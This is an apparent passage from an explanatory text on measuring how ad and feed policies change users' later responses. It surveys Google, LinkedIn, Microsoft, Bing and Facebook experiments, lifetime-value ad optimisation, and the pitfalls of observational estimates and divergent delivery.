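Users may still skip items to change their feed when an experiment randomises what they see. If the experiment fills one group's feed with celebrity news, people in that group have more reason to skip it than people who rarely see any. Their lower click rate would look like satiation even if they were only trying to change the feed. Random probe clips have the same weakness, because a user who doesn't know that a clip is random may skip it to influence later recommendations.

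Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting some answers that don't affect recommendations and telling participants so. The final survey in the X experiment was separate from the platform, so participants had no reason to answer it with their feeds in mind. But people follow accounts partly to get more posts of that kind. The survey answers and the follows both moved in a conservative direction, so the follows probably weren't only a way of adjusting the feed.

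## Advertising policies and changes in how users respond to ads

Research on advertising has produced one of the few direct measurements of a policy changing how people respond later. Advertising also has complications that a video feed lacks.

A shop that wants Ines to see its running shoes usually has to win an auction. Advertisers bid each time a page loads, and the platform typically ranks their ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Whether Ines sees the shoes depends on that prediction, on rival bids and on whether the shop has spent its daily budget. Some advertisers hold data about her that isn't in the platform's log.

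Purchases are also rare and often come days after the ad. If 0.5 per cent of people buy the shoes in a month, reliably detecting a rise to 0.525 per cent takes about 1.3 million people in each of two groups. Many logged ads also never appear on screen. *How Much Ad Viewability is Enough?* (2020) cites an estimate of about 45 per cent for display ads.

When someone's response to ads changes, the cause may be a change in attention or in taste. Suppose Ines notices 40 per cent of ads and clicks 5 per cent of those she notices, for an overall click rate of 2 per cent. If she learns that ads are seldom useful and starts to notice only 30 per cent, her click rate falls to 1.5 per cent for every brand. If she instead stops liking one brand of shoes, only her click rate for that brand falls. Advertising researchers call learned inattention "ads blindness" and its opposite "sightedness". Both fit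 the behavioural definition of a preference shift, even if what Ines likes to buy hasn't changed. An ad for a brand she has never seen could distinguish a change in attention from a change in taste.

### How Google isolated what users had learned

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied whether the ads people saw on Google's search pages changed how readily they clicked later ads. An ordinary experiment can't isolate this effect, because the group shown more ads differs from the control group in both the ads it sees now and the ads it saw before.

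| Ads seen over the past three months | Usual ad load today | Heavier ad load today |
|---|---|---|
| Usual load | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Heavier load | 4.7 | 3.7 |

An ordinary experiment compares 5.0 with 3.7, a drop of 1.3. Today's extra ads account for 1.0 of that drop, perhaps because they are less relevant, and the users' past experience accounts for the other 0.3.

One way to isolate the 0.3 is to add a post-period. After three months, Google gives both groups the usual ad load again and compares their click rates, which here are 5.0 and 4.7. Both groups are now treated the same, so any difference comes from the different ad loads they saw during those three months. A similar comparison before the experiment checks that the groups started out alike.

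The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the experiment ends. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) also describes the cookie-cookie-day design, which gives a result every day. The name refers to cookies, the browser files by which Google told users apart. One group of cookies gets the heavier load throughout. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets the usual load, and gives it the heavier load for that day only. Researchers then compare the two groups, 4.0 against 3.7, and can watch the gap develop.

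Both designs are versions of the probe test that use a whole advertising system instead of a single clip. Random assignment gives users different histories, and all users then see the same system, so the researchers don't need a choice model, a forecast or importance weights.

### What the Google study found

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. Users' readiness to click rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, and each group moved towards a new stable level. Exponential curves with a shared learning rate fitted the changes reasonably well:

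L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−βt)),

where L(t) is the learned change after t days, L∞ its final size and β the learning rate. If users completed half the change in 30 days, for example, they would complete three quarters in 60 days and seven eighths in 90.

The learned changes were often much smaller than the immediate effects. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the learned changes depended on how relevant the earlier ads were and on the quality of the pages they led to. The team used these measures to build models that predict long-term learning from short experiments. They had very few data points because each one came from a study lasting about three months. The models covered changes in which ads appeared, and the team found changes to the page design much harder to predict.

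Based on these results, Google changed its auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, with more weight on their satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, because the learned effects on smartphones were strong.

That cut doesn't reveal how large the learned effect was. Revenue from search ads is

searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click,

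so halving the ads per search halves revenue unless the other three factors together double. Some of that increase would come at once, since Google presumably removed ads that few people clicked. The rest could come from users who learned to pay more attention or who searched more often.

Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes the Google paper's account of one of these mobile launches, which expanded to another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates jumped when a cohort got the new system and then kept climbing. Once all ten cohorts had it, they differed only in how long they had seen fewer ads, so the gaps between them measured learning. Google estimated that users' response would eventually more than make up for the lost revenue.

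Google had therefore measured a preference shift and then redesigned its policy to benefit from it, which in this case meant showing fewer and better ads. Optimising for a short-term objective would have led to more ads and left users less willing to look at them.

The measurement is weaker because people who delete their cookies drop out of their group, and people annoyed by ads may stop using the site. Hohnhold and colleagues thought a bias among long-lived cookies was unlikely to explain their results, because they saw no reason for such a bias to vary with ad quality. They also found larger effects after larger changes, and ran checks in which no effect should have appeared.

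As in the sleep-reminder campaign, part of the measured change may also come from how the system reacts to its users. In the post-period, it may select different ads for people who have learned to ignore ads, and those people may search for different things. Google could check this by showing both groups the same few ads for the same searches.

### LinkedIn's feed and Microsoft's shortcut

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, applied the cookie-cookie-day idea to LinkedIn members, who log in and so can still be tracked after they clear their cookies. They varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile app from three to nine, with six as the usual setting. They gave each fixed gap to about a million members for three months. A comparison pool of about 50 million members got the unusual gap in only 0.42 per cent of sessions, or about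 one in 240.

Members who had regularly seen dense ads clicked them less often than members who saw the same density only occasionally, and members who had regularly seen sparse ads clicked more often. As at Google, the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months, which suggests that even quarter-long experiments can understate them. Members who used LinkedIn daily adapted much faster than those who had been away for a month. The experiment covered only the mobile app, so members who also used the website were less exposed to the treatment.

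The number of people interacting with ordinary posts changed measurably over the long term, but the total number of interactions did not. Yan and colleagues attribute this to less active members, who contribute little to the total. An analyst who tracked only the total would have missed the change.

In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that Microsoft could apply to any experiment without setting up extra groups. They use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the gap between treatment and control at the start of the experiment from the gap late in the experiment. In the invented example, the gap goes from −1.0 to −1.3, so the estimated learning is −0.3.

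Difference-in-differences works only if the immediate effect stays constant. Suppose people have less patience with crowded pages during the holidays, so the immediate effect of heavier ads grows from −1.0 to −1.4. The final gap is then −1.7, and difference-in-differences estimates a learning effect of −0.7. The cookie-cookie-day design still gives −0.3, because both of its groups see the heavier ad load on the same day.

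Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think seasonal changes large enough to matter are rare. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to use modelling to correct for changes in the immediate effect. The two views are compatible if Microsoft's experiments produce large learned effects, as one on its MSN homepage did. That experiment replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened a mail app, and clicks rose by 28 per cent. The rise shrank day by day as confused users worked out what the button now did. The extra groups are worth the added effort when effects are as subtle as those in Google's search ads.

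Some effects of advertising may take years to appear. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment in which Facebook showed no ads to a random group of users. It found no significant difference between that group and other users in how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook. This doesn't show whether years of advertising changed how people respond to ads, since the ad-free group had none to respond to. Facebook could test this by showing both groups the same ads for a few weeks.

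### Policies that maximise clicks per visitor

*Logistic Markov Decision Processes* (2017) cites the Google study as evidence against choosing ads only by their predicted immediate clicks. A common alternative is to maximise lifetime value, the total a company earns from a person over all their visits.

*Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) measures lifetime value as clicks per visitor, whereas click rate is clicks per visit. In its illustration, one policy gets a click on half of all visits but nobody comes back, so it gets 0.5 clicks per visitor. Another gets 6 clicks from 4 people over 17 visits, which is a click rate of only 35 per cent but 1.5 clicks per visitor. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a car company that first shows people an attractive finance offer and a service deal,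 and only later a discount on the car.

They tested the approach on the websites of two banks. The first had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions in a month, of which about 20,000 came from visitors who saw random offers. The second had twelve offers and four million interactions, 250,000 of them with random offers. The system's record of each visitor included how often they had seen each offer, their past clicks and the time since their last visit.

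Theocharous and colleagues trained the long-horizon policy with fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that retrains a prediction model on the logged visits in each round. The policy can get worse from one round to the next, so they kept the version with the best guaranteed performance on separate random data.

To calculate the guarantee, they weight each visitor's clicks by the importance weights for that visitor's offers. With X̂ as the average weighted total, σ its standard deviation across n visitors and t a constant set by the confidence level, one version of the lower bound is

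X̂ − tσ/√n.

If 10,000 visitors have an average of 0.05 clicks and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent lower bound is about 0.034. A bank whose present policy earns 0.03 clicks per visitor could adopt the new policy with some confidence. This bound assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. A more cautious version avoids that assumption but usually gives a much lower figure. A third version, based on resampling the data, is less conservative but can be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

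The long-horizon policies outperformed the myopic ones, but the data held little information about the effects of past offers. Only about 5 per cent of visits were repeat visits. If that share applied to the first bank's random data, and half of those data were used for the final test, the test would contain about 500 repeat visits, and a particular pair of offers on successive visits would occur about ten times.

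Like the other long-horizon objectives, lifetime value rewards a policy for profitable changes in what people respond to. If a series of finance ads makes someone more comfortable with debt and she later clicks loan offers she would once have ignored, those clicks raise the policy's score. The confidence bound protects the bank only against a bad estimate of clicks, so a policy that profited from that change would also pass.

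A longer horizon can still protect users when harm eventually costs the company money. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, and later some leave. Under a lifetime objective, those departures would count against the change.

The banks could have tested whether their ads changed what visitors responded to. On each visitor's first visit, they randomly assigned that person to see either random or targeted offers for the rest of the campaign. If they had then shown everyone the same random offers for a few weeks, any difference between the groups would have come from the earlier ads, as in Google's post-period.

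*Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems, with Applications to Digital Marketing* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) forecasts a policy's value when users' responses change over time. Like Prognosticator, it bases the forecast on estimates of the policy's value in past periods. On real marketing data, its forecasts had much lower error than estimates from methods that assume nothing changes. Unlike OPEN, the method doesn't account for the ads' own effect on later responses.

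Ad sequences can also matter within minutes. In *Optimizing User Engagement Through Adaptive Ad Sequencing* (2023), Rafieian uses data from a mobile ad network to design a policy that considers how each ad affects responses to later ads in the same session. He estimates that it would raise engagement by about 6 per cent over common industry practice. Nearly all of the gain comes from stronger responses to each ad rather than longer sessions. The policy also shows a greater variety of ads, so part of its advantage may come from keeping people's attention. A gain within a session is not evidence that people's tastes have changed by the next day. *How Much Ad Viewability is Enough?* cites a study by Rutz and Bucklin in which display ads influenced what people browsed in the current session but had no effect on later ones.

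### Random thresholds in Bing's auctions

Random changes to the ad auction can produce logs suitable for reweighting. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing did this in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. An ad needs a minimum score to appear above Bing's search results. For some searches, Bing multiplied that minimum by a random number and recorded the number. An analyst can then estimate what a higher minimum would have done by giving more weight to searches where the random number was high.

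The weights depend only on the distribution of that one number. Calculating the probability of every possible arrangement of ads would be much harder, and many arrangements would be too rare to evaluate. The method can predict results only for thresholds within the range that Bing tried.

These estimates describe immediate effects, with bids and users' habits as they were when Bing recorded the data. If a higher threshold removes poor ads, users may gradually pay more attention to the rest, and advertisers may change their bids. Bottou and colleagues treat such responses as slow adjustments towards a new equilibrium. For a small change in the threshold θ, the total effect on clicks Y has the form

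dY/dθ = ∂Y/∂θ + (∂Y/∂g)(dg/dθ),

where g is whatever adjusts slowly, such as users' readiness to click. The first term is the immediate effect, which the random log can supply. Suppose a slightly higher threshold loses 3 clicks per 1,000 searches at once, but users' growing attention eventually adds 4. The policy gains 1 click in the long run, although the log alone would show a loss of 3. To estimate the second term, an analyst needs a theory of how people adjust or a long experiment like Google's.

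Bottou and colleagues use economic theory to predict how advertisers' bids would move after a small change. They assume that advertisers bid up to the point where an extra click costs as much as it is worth to them. Real advertisers may adjust too slowly for anyone to verify the prediction. In an internal pricing note published by the US Justice Department, staff at Google (2023) worried that price changes might cumulatively lead advertisers to move their budgets elsewhere over quarters or years, timescales the company could not track. Experiments that randomise users can't measure this response, because the same advertisers bid for both groups.

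### Observational estimates checked against experiments

Most advertisers have only ordinary logs, so they must compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. Researchers can check such comparisons against Facebook's experiments. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) did an early check using 15 experiments and found that observational methods often missed the true effect, even after adjusting for extensive information about users.

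In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than advertisers normally have. They tried matching, which compares users with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad, and double machine learning, which uses flexible models to adjust for both who saw the ad and who would have responded anyway. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome.

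| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29 | 83 | 173 |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18 | 58 | 176 |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5 | 24 | 64 |

For the late steps, the better method's median was nearly five times the experimental median. This gap reflects hidden confounding in real campaigns. Facebook's system directs ads to people who are likely to respond, and even thousands of recorded facts did not capture everything that made those people different.

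The errors matter for preference shaping because the immediate effect of an ad is easier to estimate than a change in tastes. A study of whether last month's ads changed this month's tastes has the same selection problem at every auction, and the effect is usually smaller. An analyst who found that people who saw many of a brand's ads later responded to it 20 per cent more would have little reason to credit the ads. Selection produced false gaps of that size in Facebook's data, where the median estimate for late steps was 19 percentage points too high.

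### Ad tests that reach different people

Even an advertiser that runs an experiment may not get a fair comparison. Braun and Schwartz (2025) describe this problem, which they call divergent delivery, in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*. When an advertiser tests two ads against each other, the platform's delivery system still shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond best, so the two ads reach different audiences.

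Suppose bargain hunters click any shoe ad 4 per cent of the time and everyone else clicks 1 per cent of the time. The platform shows an ad about price to an audience that is 80 per cent bargain hunters, and an ad about style to an audience that is 20 per cent bargain hunters. The price ad gets a click rate of 3.4 per cent and the style ad 1.6 per cent, although each person is equally likely to click either ad.

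As with the hidden celebrity fans, this imbalance could be mistaken for shaping. If the company later offered both audiences a discount, people who had seen the price ad would respond more, as though the ad had made them care about price.

A company can avoid this if the platform randomly assigns people to groups before any auction, then reports the later responses of everyone in each group, including those who never saw the ad. The groups start out alike, so the delivery system can't create a false difference between them. But including people who never saw the ad dilutes the measured effect. If the ad reaches 10 per cent of a group and raises those people's later purchase rate by half a percentage point, the group's rate rises by only 0.05 points. With a purchase rate of around 0.5 per cent, the company would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably.
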